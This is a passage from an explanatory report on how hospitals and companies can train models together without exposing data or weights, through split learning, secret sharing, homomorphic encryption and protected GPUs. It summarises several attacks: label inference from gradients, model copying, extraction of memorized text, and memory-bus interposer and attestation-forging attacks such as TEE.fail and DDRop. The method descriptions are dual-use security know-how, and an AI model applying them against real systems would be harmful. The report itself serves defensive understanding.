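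Li and colleagues tested this on advertising data, where the secret was whether a user had bought a product. Ranking users by the length of their gradients gave an AUC consistently above 0.9. Comparing the gradients' directions gave an AUC of 1 at the stages of training they plotted, but this test assumed that the attacker had the gradient of one known buyer. Without a known example, A could sort the gradients into two groups by direction and guess that the people in the smaller group had cancer.

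These two tests work only when there are two possible labels. *LEA* (2026) describes an attack that also works with more than two. According to *VTarbel* (2025), other researchers have recovered every label by solving a system of linear equations built from the attacker's own data and the gradients.

The registry can add noise to the gradients. Li and colleagues designed a method that shapes this noise to hide labels as well as possible for a given loss of accuracy. Standard differential privacy does not fit this case, because both parties already know whose records they used, and the registry must send a separate gradient for each patient instead of an average.

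A can also try to read labels from its own smashed data, since training may have sorted the patients into groups. *LADSG* (2025) notes that attackers often use a few known labels, in one case 0.08% of the total. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that such attacks succeed mainly because the data already falls into groups that match the labels. When they relabeled the data so that the labels no longer matched these groups, the attacks did much worse or failed entirely. Moving the cut three layers closer to the input made the attacks no better than guessing.

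Moving the cut this way can protect the other party's labels, but it leaves A with fewer layers, which makes passive attacks on A's scans easier. It also does not stop labels from leaking through gradients.

### Lending out a reduced model

Suppose a company will not release its large model, and a hospital wants to adapt the model but will not release its records. In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) propose that the company send the hospital a reduced version. This version includes the first two and last two layers unchanged, as an adapter. The company drops many of the layers in between and may train the remaining ones, called the emulator, to imitate the full set. The hospital trains the adapter on its records while keeping the emulator fixed. It then returns the adapter, and the company puts it back into the full model.

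The emulator must be good enough to guide the training but too weak to replace the original. The table shows the results for GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, after the researchers reduced its 44 middle layers to 16.

| Test | Original, no tuning | Reduced model after tuning | Original with returned adapter | Original tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 23.0% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
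| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 1.5% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 83.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The returned adapter improved the original model on all three tests. On SciQ, however, the reduced model did almost as well, so the hospital could just keep it. The problem was worse for images. With two large vision models, the tuned reduced version came within one percentage point of the full one on all six tests. An X-ray model might therefore get little protection, unless diagnosis is hard enough to need the missing layers.

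The company can weaken the emulator, but then the adapter learns less. *ScaleOT* (2024) lets the company adjust this balance, and *GradOT* (2025) creates the emulator without extra training. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the emulator still leaks information about the original model.

The hospital's records are not completely safe either. The company has the adapter's weights from before and after training, which is what an attacker needs to recover training examples from a model with planted traps. Xiao and colleagues left open whether anyone could reconstruct the records or the full model from the parts the two sides exchange. The finished model also runs on the company's computers, so the hospital has to send the company new patients' data.

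### Modules that a party can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, lets each data owner train a separate part of a language model. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several modules, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token.

Each owner copies the expert modules of the same public model and trains the copy on private data alongside the public expert. The public expert and the attention layers stay fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public one, the experts work reasonably well together, even though their owners never trained them together.

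Each owner also trains a row of numbers for the router. Suppose a token's list of numbers is (1, 2), and the rows for the public expert and hospitals A and B are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). Multiplying each row by the token's list, number by number, and adding the results gives scores of 3, 4 and 2. A model that uses two experts at a time would send the token to A's expert and the public one. A can withdraw by having its row and expert deleted, and nobody has to retrain the rest.

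The researchers combined a public expert with seven others, trained on text such as news, code and math that stood in for private data. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4, a gain of 24%, although the abstract gives 41%. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. But each owner had enough text to train on 50 billion tokens, and a hospital with 1,000 patients would have far too little to train an expert of this size.

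This arrangement avoids gradient inversion during training, because owners share only finished modules. It does not hide the weights, since anyone who runs the model needs the experts. Withdrawal is also limited, because A cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

The experts can also reveal memorized text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the math data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model, which had not trained on this data, 1.6% from a separate model trained on the math data, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the math expert. An attacker with the weights could turn off the other experts, so 0.7% may understate the risk. The researchers advise owners of sensitive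 data to train their experts with differential privacy.

### Weights that change while others hold them

In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) want many strangers to train a large model together and sell access to it. This works only if no participant can obtain all the weights. The participants divide the model into stages of consecutive layers, and several computers hold copies of each stage. The researchers assume that most participants are honest and that no group can supply more than a small share of the computers. But a dishonest participant could repeatedly leave and rejoin under a new name, collecting a different stage each time.

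To prevent this, neighboring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 2 and the next begins by multiplying by 3, so together they multiply by 6. If the first weight is multiplied by 5 and the second divided by 5, they become 10 and 0.6, and the product is still 6. A thief who has the old 2 and the new 0.6 gets 1.2. The real method uses large random matrices instead of the number 5:

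$$V \leftarrow VT \qquad\text{and}\qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

$V$ is the last table of weights in one stage, $U$ is the first in the next, and $T$ is a new random matrix for each change. The two stages are supposed to delete $T$ after using it. Making a change every 30 seconds lengthened answer times by about 3% and raised GPU memory use by 10%. Training small language models this way gave almost the same results as ordinary training.

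Colluders can convert weights between neighboring time steps, so they need every stage within three steps in a row. If they control a share $p$ of the computers and there are $R$ copies of each of $S$ stages, their chance of success over $T$ time steps (here $T$ is a number, not a matrix) is approximately

$$(T-2)(3pR)^S$$

The table uses the more exact version of this formula for one year, with 10 copies of each stage and a change every 30 seconds.

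| Share of computers the colluders control | Chance with 10 stages | Chance with 30 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 78% | Practically zero |
| 2% | Practically certain | 0.006% |
| 5% | Practically certain | Practically certain |

The formula assumes that the protocol keeps assigning computers to stages at random. Long and colleagues propose keeping computers in place and making newcomers wait, which should lower these chances. However, this could allow an attack that the formula does not cover. A computer that stays in place receives every matrix its stage shares with its neighbors, so colluders who held every second stage for long enough could record all the matrices and use them to align the missing stages, even if they collected those stages at different times.

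Colluders with a complete but mismatched set of weights can also try to repair it by training. For a language model with a billion parameters, this took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach the same moderate performance from scratch, and about 80% for better performance. The researchers tested all this on single machines, not across a real network. The method does not stop customers from distilling the model through its answers.

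This design protects the weights but not the training data. The researchers expect the data to be open, and participants see the numbers that pass between stages, much as the server does in split learning. The design would also give three hospitals little protection from one another. If each held a third of the layers, A and B together would lack only C's third and could train a replacement on their own 9,000 scans.

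## Training on encrypted or secret-shared data

Split learning and the other ways of dividing a model leave some numbers readable, such as smashed data, gradients or the weights of a few layers. Cryptography can hide all of them during training. In multi-party computation, several computers train the model on data split into random-looking shares. In homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted numbers that it cannot decrypt.

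### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Suppose the technology company runs one server, a university runs another, and the two do not collude. To split a pixel with value 6 into two shares, hospital A picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and sends it to the first server. It sends 25 to the second, because 81 + 25 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 100. Masked sums use the same arithmetic, but here the servers go on calculating with the shares. Either share alone is consistent with every possible pixel value, so it reveals nothing about the pixel. The servers also hold the weights as shares, so neither has the model.

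Addition takes little work because each server can do its part alone. If the shares of $x = 6$ are 81 and 25 and those of $y = 4$ are 37 and 67, the first server adds 81 and 37 to get 18 on the circle of 100 numbers, and the second adds 25 and 67 to get 92. These two results are shares of the sum, 10. Multiplying by a number that both servers know is just as easy. As *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains, servers can therefore apply a table of public weights without exchanging a message.

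Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because part of the answer is 81 × 67, and neither server has both of those shares. The standard solution, from 1991, uses a triple prepared in advance. It consists of shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product, $c$. Suppose $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 6$. The servers subtract $a$ from $x$ and $b$ from $y$, share by share, and tell each other the results. Both now know that $x - a = 4$ and $y - b = 1$, and they use

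$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b) = 6 + 4\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 1 = 24$$

Each server works this out with its own shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and only the first adds the final 4 × 1.

| Number | First server | Second server | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| $y$ | 37 | 67 | 4 |
| $a$ | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| $b$ | 90 | 13 | 3 |
| $c$ | 71 | 35 | 6 |
| $x - a$ (revealed) | 31 | 73 | 4 |
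| $y - b$ (revealed) | 47 | 54 | 1 |
| $xy$ | 85 | 39 | 24 |

The revealed 4 and 1 do not give away $x$ or $y$, because $a$ and $b$ could be anything. The servers need a new triple for the next pair of numbers. If they used the same $a$ to hide another pixel, the difference between the two revealed values would equal the difference between the two pixels.

In *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017), either the servers make the triples together by a slow cryptographic method, or the data owners make them, which is much faster. With the faster option, a data owner who colluded with one of the servers might reconstruct the weights in the middle of training, which would reveal something about the other owners' data. *VeilTune* instead has a separate dealer make the triples and relies on it not to collude with either party.

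### Why comparisons cost the most

Computing a ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative, and neither server can do this from its own share. If the upper half of the circle stands for negative numbers, shares of 81 and 25 mean 6, while shares of 81 and 12 mean 93, or −7. The first server holds 81 in both cases. To find the sign, the servers convert their shares into shares of binary digits and evaluate a logic circuit on them, exchanging messages at each stage. The result is a secret bit, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the servers multiply the original number by it.

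Mohassel and Zhang measured the difference by replacing ReLU with squaring, which takes only one multiplication. Training time after the triples were prepared fell from 4,240 seconds to 653, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. But preparing the triples took slightly longer, because squaring uses more of them.

Language models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots, which servers have to compute using additions, multiplications and comparisons. *VeilTune* reports that matrix multiplication accounts for 9% of the communication in a training step made from standard components, and that these functions account for nearly all the rest.

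Fractions cause a different problem because the servers store them as large whole numbers and have to cut off surplus digits after every multiplication. Each server can do this to its own share without sending anything, but occasionally the shares wrap around the end of the number range and the result is wildly wrong. A training step makes millions of these cuts. In *VeilTune*'s tests, these errors spoiled about 10% of steps for the shortest texts and half for the longest. The protocol detects a spoiled step by its enormous gradient and cancels it with a secret bit, so neither party learns which steps were dropped. Without this check, accuracy on one task was 52.7%, close to guessing, instead of 65.7%.

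### From handwritten digits to a language model

*SecureML* was the first system to train neural networks this way. It used two servers and stayed secure even if one of them colluded with any number of data owners, provided everyone followed the protocol. The network had about 118,000 weights and was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits in 15 passes. Training took about 82 hours, including an estimated 81 hours to generate the triples, but only seven hours in total when the data owners supplied the triples.

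Ordinary training of that network needs roughly 600 billion arithmetic operations, which would take one processor about a minute. By this rough estimate, *SecureML* was about 5,000 times slower when its servers generated the triples and 400 times slower when the data owners did. Those figures are for servers in the same region with a fast connection. With one server on each coast of the United States, a single step took over half an hour, mostly to generate triples, and all 7,000 steps would have taken about six months.

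By 2019, researchers using three servers had trained a convolutional network to over 99% accuracy on the same digits. The hospitals could also run the servers themselves. CrypTen, an open-source library, can train networks among any number of parties that follow the protocol, and *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) describes it as the only released library known to do so. If each hospital held one of three shares, A and B could not reconstruct C's scans even by pooling their shares, as long as the triples came from someone they could not influence.

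Training on secret-shared data is already practical for small medical models. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes how three dedicated servers trained a model on immune-cell data in about 20 minutes, or 45 minutes when the connection was five times slower. The institutions that supplied the data could go offline once they had sent their shares. In a related test, a model trained this way estimated the proportion of leukemia cells in a sample with an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary model.

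Language models take far longer to train this way. The table compares three ways of adapting RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights. Each requires two parties or servers that follow the protocol and do not collude. The times are for training the model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the accuracy is an average over four tasks.

| Method | What it trains | Time | Communication | Average accuracy |
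|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB | 80.5% |
| SecP-Tuning | A short list of numbers added to each text | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB | 76.9% |
| VeilTune | A LoRA add-on with about 131,000 weights | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB | 82.2% |

The first two times come from *SecP-Tuning* (2025). Its method saves time by never computing a gradient on shares. The servers calculate the model's answers, and the data owner opens them, calculates the loss and tries a different list of numbers. VeilTune computes gradients on shares, but only for the last eight of the model's 24 layers. The base model is public, so the data owner can run the first 16 layers alone. *VeilTune* claims to be the first protocol to fine-tune a language model with the whole gradient calculation in multi-party computation. That seems inconsistent with the full fine-tuning that *SecP-Tuning* had already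 reported.

VeilTune's 2.5 hours exclude the preparation of triples, which adds about a quarter to the communication. In that time, the model trained on only 32 short reviews, going through them 150 times at about a minute per step. Ordinary training of the entire model on the same batch would take roughly a tenth of a second on an A100, the GPU used in the test, so VeilTune was some 500 times slower even though it trained only an add-on. A single pass through 10,000 patient reports would take VeilTune about five hours if they were as short as the reviews, and about 25 hours if they were 100 tokens each. Over a slower connection of 200 million bits per second, training would take about 11 times as long.

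RoBERTa-large appears to be the largest model that anyone has fine-tuned entirely on shares. It has about a thousandth as many weights as the Qwen model used as a teacher in the distillation experiments. Training on longer texts takes more time and data transfer. With 512 tokens per text, one step of full fine-tuning took more than ten minutes and 970 GB of communication.

*PriFFT* (2025) combines secret sharing with federated learning to hide the joint weights as well as the updates, with a minor loss of accuracy.

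### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which can add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. A toy version on a circle of 1,000 numbers shows how. With a secret key $s$, the hospital encrypts a message $m$ by picking a random number $a$ and a small error $e$, and sending $a$ together with

$$b = a\,s + 100\,m + e$$

Let the key be 37. To encrypt 2, the hospital might pick $a = 15$ and an error of 3, which gives $b = 758$. To encrypt 3, it might pick $a = 8$ and an error of 4, which gives $b = 600$. The server adds the two pairs and gets 23 and 358. To decrypt, the hospital subtracts 23 × 37 from 358, which leaves 507 on the circle, and rounds to 500, which represents the answer, 5.

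Anyone who knew a few messages could solve for the key if the errors were left out. Including the errors, and using long lists of numbers in place of $a$ and $s$, turns finding the key into a problem called Learning With Errors, which cryptographers believe is hard.

The errors, or noise, grow with every calculation. Adding turned errors of 3 and 4 into 7, and multiplying increases them more. The two ciphertexts hide 203 and 304, and a scheme that multiplies these and divides by 100 gets 617, which still rounds to 6 but has an error of 17. If the server multiplies twice more by an encrypted 1 with an error of 4, the hidden number becomes 642 and then 667. The hospital would decrypt that as 7 instead of the correct answer, 6.

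Craig Gentry found a way around this in 2009, called bootstrapping. The hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of the key. The server uses it to run the decryption procedure on the noisy number while everything stays encrypted, which produces a fresh encryption of the same message. The only remaining noise comes from the refreshing itself. Refreshing is a long calculation, so designers try to do it rarely. But training involves a long chain of multiplications, and a ReLU makes the chain longer if the server has to approximate it with additions and multiplications.

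*EncFormer* (2026) combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation to run language models on private text. This takes roughly 30,000 times as long as running them on an ordinary GPU, so a small model that normally answers in 4.5 milliseconds would take over two minutes. Training would require more computation than this, because it also needs the gradients.

### Encrypting the updates or the whole run

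Encrypting only the updates takes much less computation. The hospitals train on readable scans and encrypt the updates they send. The server only adds these encrypted updates together, so little noise builds up and they don't need to be refreshed. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) reports that, in a test with four participants, the time for a round of training a convolutional network rose from 10.6 to 17.3 seconds. The model learned almost as well as without encryption.

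This protects about as much as secure aggregation does, and every hospital still gets the joint weights. The protection also depends on who can decrypt. In *FedShield-LLM* (2025), participants encrypt their LoRA updates, and a third-party server can decrypt the merged result. Anyone who can decrypt the sum without others' help can also decrypt any individual update they obtain. *MOSAIC-FL* uses a threshold scheme, in which several participants must cooperate to decrypt.

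Encrypting the whole training run would let the hospitals send their scans to the company and have it do the training. They would have to split the key among themselves, or hospital A could decrypt hospital C's scans. Existing systems encrypt less of the run. *SecP-Tuning* mentions BlindTuner, which first uses a pretrained model to extract features from the data, and a version of BlindTuner for biomedical images.

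*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) has the server multiply encrypted numbers by the base model's public weights, while the data owner keeps the LoRA weights and handles the nonlinear steps. Because the owner decrypts intermediate results during training, little noise builds up, but the owner must stay online throughout. This method suits one hospital that wants to rent computing power, but it does not by itself let several hospitals combine their data.

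### The 2026 lattice results

Learning With Errors is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* connects the main homomorphic schemes to this problem. Many schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern speeds up calculations but might also help an attacker.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern to attack some versions of Learning With Errors on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined it in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, but its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as each structured component gets larger. CIRG estimated that using it against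 the current US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which is vastly more computation than known attacks need. Anthropic reported no faster attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured ones.

CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, and its estimates of how hard the attack would be cover only the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standards use structures of size 256, 512 or 1,024, far smaller than the attack requires. Homomorphic schemes often use sizes in the thousands or more, so this reassurance does not necessarily apply to them, but the assessment does not show that anyone can break them. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and leaves open whether these will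 threaten practical systems. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.

The hospitals have reason to follow this work, because a company that kept their encrypted scans could decrypt them later if someone found a better attack. A single additive share does not have this weakness, because it is a random number and no computer can recover any of the scan from it. But both shares have to travel to the servers, usually over encrypted internet connections. Someone who recorded both of A's shares in transit and later broke the encryption could add them up and see the scan. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results, pose no immediate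 threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

### What hidden training leaves exposed

If the hospitals reconstruct the finished weights from the shares, the model can reveal its training data just as if they had trained it on unencrypted data. Mohassel and Zhang point out that the servers can add the noise for differential privacy to the shares before anyone reconstructs the model.

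These methods also hide false data. If C labeled its tumor scans as healthy, nobody could notice by looking at the scans. However, the servers can test the hidden model on each hospital's hidden scans separately and reveal only the accuracy. An unusually low score for C would be a reason to ask questions, though it might only mean that C's patients are different. Most of these systems also assume that the servers follow the protocol and don't falsify calculations. *SecP-Tuning* acknowledges that protection against servers that cheat is more realistic but much slower.

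The hospitals could also keep the finished model in shares and use it jointly, so that none of them ever had a copy to sell. Every diagnosis would then need a secure calculation, and whoever received the answers could still train a copy on them. In *VeilTune*'s experiments on earlier protocols, a data owner who saw the hidden states for 32 texts built a copy that agreed with the secret add-on on 99.2% of new film reviews. With only logits, agreement was about 94%.

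The attack achieved less on film reviews than these figures suggest. On the three easier tasks, a model that the data owner trained without stolen information agreed with the original on up to 92.2% of inputs. On the hardest task, such a model agreed on at most 72.4%, while the copies agreed on 82.9% to 93.0%. VeilTune prevents the attack during training by showing the data owner nothing that depends on the add-on. It does not protect the finished model from customers who query it.

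## Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. The processor encrypts whatever leaves this area but calculates on ordinary numbers inside it, which is far faster than calculating on shares or encrypted numbers. The three hospitals could therefore send all their scans to the technology company's machine and train one model there, without showing the company either the scans or the weights. They would proceed as follows:

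1. The hospitals agree on a training program. A reviewer they trust reads its source code, builds the program and calculates its checksum, or fingerprint.
2. The company starts the program in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that stays inside the chip. The processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. Each hospital sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report with this number, the fingerprint and a public key that the program has just created. Engineers call this exchange remote attestation.
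4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the reviewer's. If they match, it sends the key to its encrypted scans, locked so that only the program should be able to open it.
5. The program decrypts the scans, trains the model and releases only what the hospitals agreed on.

Suppose the reviewer's fingerprint is 7F31. If the company added a line of code that copied every scan to its own disk, the fingerprint might become C20A. The processor would sign C20A, and the hospitals would withhold their keys because it doesn't match 7F31.

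The hospitals also have to decide what leaves the machine. If each of them gets the finished weights, A can still sell a copy. The training program could instead encrypt the weights with a key that only an approved diagnosis program can obtain. Neither the hospitals nor the company would then hold readable weights, though clinics could still train copies of the model on its diagnoses. The training program could also add the noise for differential privacy, so nobody outside the protected area would see an exact gradient.

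### From the chip maker to the code reviewer

According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each of its Blackwell GPUs leaves the factory with a private signing key that no software can read. The GPU starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The GPU also needs a main processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD, which runs the protected virtual machine and the GPU's driver. An attestation service compares reports from both chips with a list of known good versions before the program gets any keys.

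The hospitals therefore depend on several parties besides the company.

| Party | What the hospitals rely on | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the CPU and GPU | The signing keys stay secret, and the chips work as described | Forged reports from unprotected machines |
| Authors of the firmware | It has no flaws that an administrator can exploit | Reading protected memory with software alone |
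| Attestation service | It rejects stolen keys and outdated versions | Trust in a machine with known flaws |
| Code reviewer | The program does only what the hospitals agreed | A program that leaks scans and still passes every check |
| Whoever controls the building | Nobody attaches equipment to the machine | Physical attacks on the memory |

Although the hospitals can choose their own reviewer, they cannot easily check the hardware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined Nvidia's system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and described it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

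Attestation also shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could let a client check a genuine machine's report and then divert the client's data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private processing in WhatsApp.

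### What Nvidia's chips encrypt

Nvidia calls its version confidential computing and introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU and the protected virtual machine encrypt everything they send each other. When eight Hopper GPUs work together, however, they do not encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 also encrypt this traffic, in groups of up to eight.

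Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights during training, is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory encryption as a new feature of Blackwell, but the researchers had no Blackwell machine to test. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations control access to this memory but store the weights in readable form, because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. The later account is more convincing because Nertney and Mandakolathur list encrypted NVLink among Blackwell's improvements but not encrypted memory. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker cannot simply plug a device in between the two. Even with encrypted memory, the chip must calculate with readable weights, and it would still emit the radio signals that have let researchers extract weights from smaller GPUs.

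The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected group, according to Nvidia. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start to offer it in the second half of 2026.

### How much it slows training

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained language models on eight B200s with the protection on and off. They work for a confidential computing company, but they compared both settings on the same machine and published their configurations.

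| Model | Time per step without protection | Time per step with protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

All the extra time came from encrypting the data the GPUs sent one another, so a model that fits on one GPU would avoid that delay. The hospitals' X-ray model would easily fit. Each GPU exchanges encrypted data with the CPU at about 10 GB per second, so 10,000 scans of 2 MB each would take two seconds to load.

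An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), suggested a far greater slowdown. Protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for a version of GPT-2. The GPUs exchanged gradients in 142 separate rounds per step, which required 1,704 cryptographic operations. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown for GPT-2 to about three times. Nvidia had not yet released the software for using several protected GPUs together, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own programs. The 2026 figures are a better guide to Blackwell because they come from Nvidia's actual system.

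Neither study shows how much protection would slow the largest training runs, which use many machines. With protection on, a B200 cannot send data directly to a GPU in another machine. The data has to pass through both machines' CPUs, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay. The 16-bit gradients for 41 billion weights take up 82 GB. As a rough estimate, eight GPUs each sending an equal share at 10 GB per second would need about a second to move them out of one machine, and each training step might require several such transfers.

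Protected hardware slows running a finished model less than it slows training one. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1 to 3% in well-configured systems, but 35 to 39% on one GPU with standard software they had not adapted. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed, though it measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% in its own tests on eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra systems.

### Who uses it

Google's new training system for its Android keyboard already works this way. Google wants the model and also runs the machines, so phone owners have to rely on the chip makers and on whoever reviews the code.

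Most of the uses Nvidia promotes involve running finished models. Apple plans to use Nvidia's protected GPUs for some of the AI features on its devices, and Dell and SpaceXAI use them to protect a model's weights on customers' premises. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models use dedicated servers owned by other companies. The model's owner operates the whole server, and the company that supplies the server has no access. This suits a single developer worried about weight theft better than three hospitals that do not want any one of them to control the machine.

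OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard that would tie weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Attacks on the memory bus

The CPU keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. It encrypts the data first, but someone with physical access to the machine can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. Two groups of researchers did this in 2025.

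The first group, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read the encrypted traffic. Server processors use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value at the same memory location into the same code. If a location can hold only "yes" or "no" and an attacker sees the codes K4, K4, P9 and K4, learning what one code means reveals all four values. In an attack called WireTap, the group used this weakness on DDR4, an older type of memory, to extract the key that signs reports for SGX, an Intel system that protects individual programs. They built the interposer from second-hand electronics and got the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

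Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham altered the traffic instead. Their attack, Battering RAM, also targets DDR4. The interposer passes data along normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) confirmed that this allowed the researchers to read and change SGX memory at will. The attack also defeated SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines. KU Leuven said the device cost less than 50 euros.

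The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then extended its method to DDR5, the newer type of memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster: TEE.fail* that the equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for such a setup. They built the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the operating system to place the data they wanted in the one memory module they were watching.

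When the Intel processor signs a report, it uses a few bits of its secret key at a time to choose entries from a table. The researchers matched the encrypted entries to see which ones it chose, and recovered the key from a single signature. With that key, they could sign a false report for any machine, even an unprotected one. They forged reports for SGX and for TDX, which is Intel's protection for virtual machines. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

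In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed *DDRop*, an attack that makes the memory ignore new data. If a protected program changes a counter from 7 to 8, the interposer can make the module discard the 8. The processor later reads the old 7, which decrypts without an error, and cannot tell that the value is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge reports. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker also needs control of the server.

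DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed. That weakens one of the defenses the WireTap researchers had suggested, which was to require a faster memory bus, as SecurityWeek reported.

### Attacks without physical access

Other attacks from 2026 need only software, though the attacker must control the machine, as the company would. *Mior* (2026) redirects signals inside an AMD processor while the processor sets up its memory protection. The startup checks succeed, but part of the protection is missing, so an administrator can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

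*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processors' attestation depends on this secret, so the attack undermines the proof that a machine is running up-to-date software.

### Were the graphics processors affected?

None of these attacks broke a GPU's own encryption. Nvidia's encryption changes with every message, so identical data looks different each time it is sent. Both ends also count the messages, so an attacker cannot replay an old one. These measures address the kinds of weakness that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit in the CPU's memory.

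But a protected GPU depends on the CPU beside it. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to forge a report for an unprotected machine, then combined it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The two reports passed the checks in software that relied on both, although the GPU work ran without protection. If the company did this, the hospitals would see two reports that appeared valid and send it the keys to their scans.

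### Outside the guarantee

Intel and AMD do not consider physical attacks a failure of their products. *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel again called such attacks out of scope and said a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

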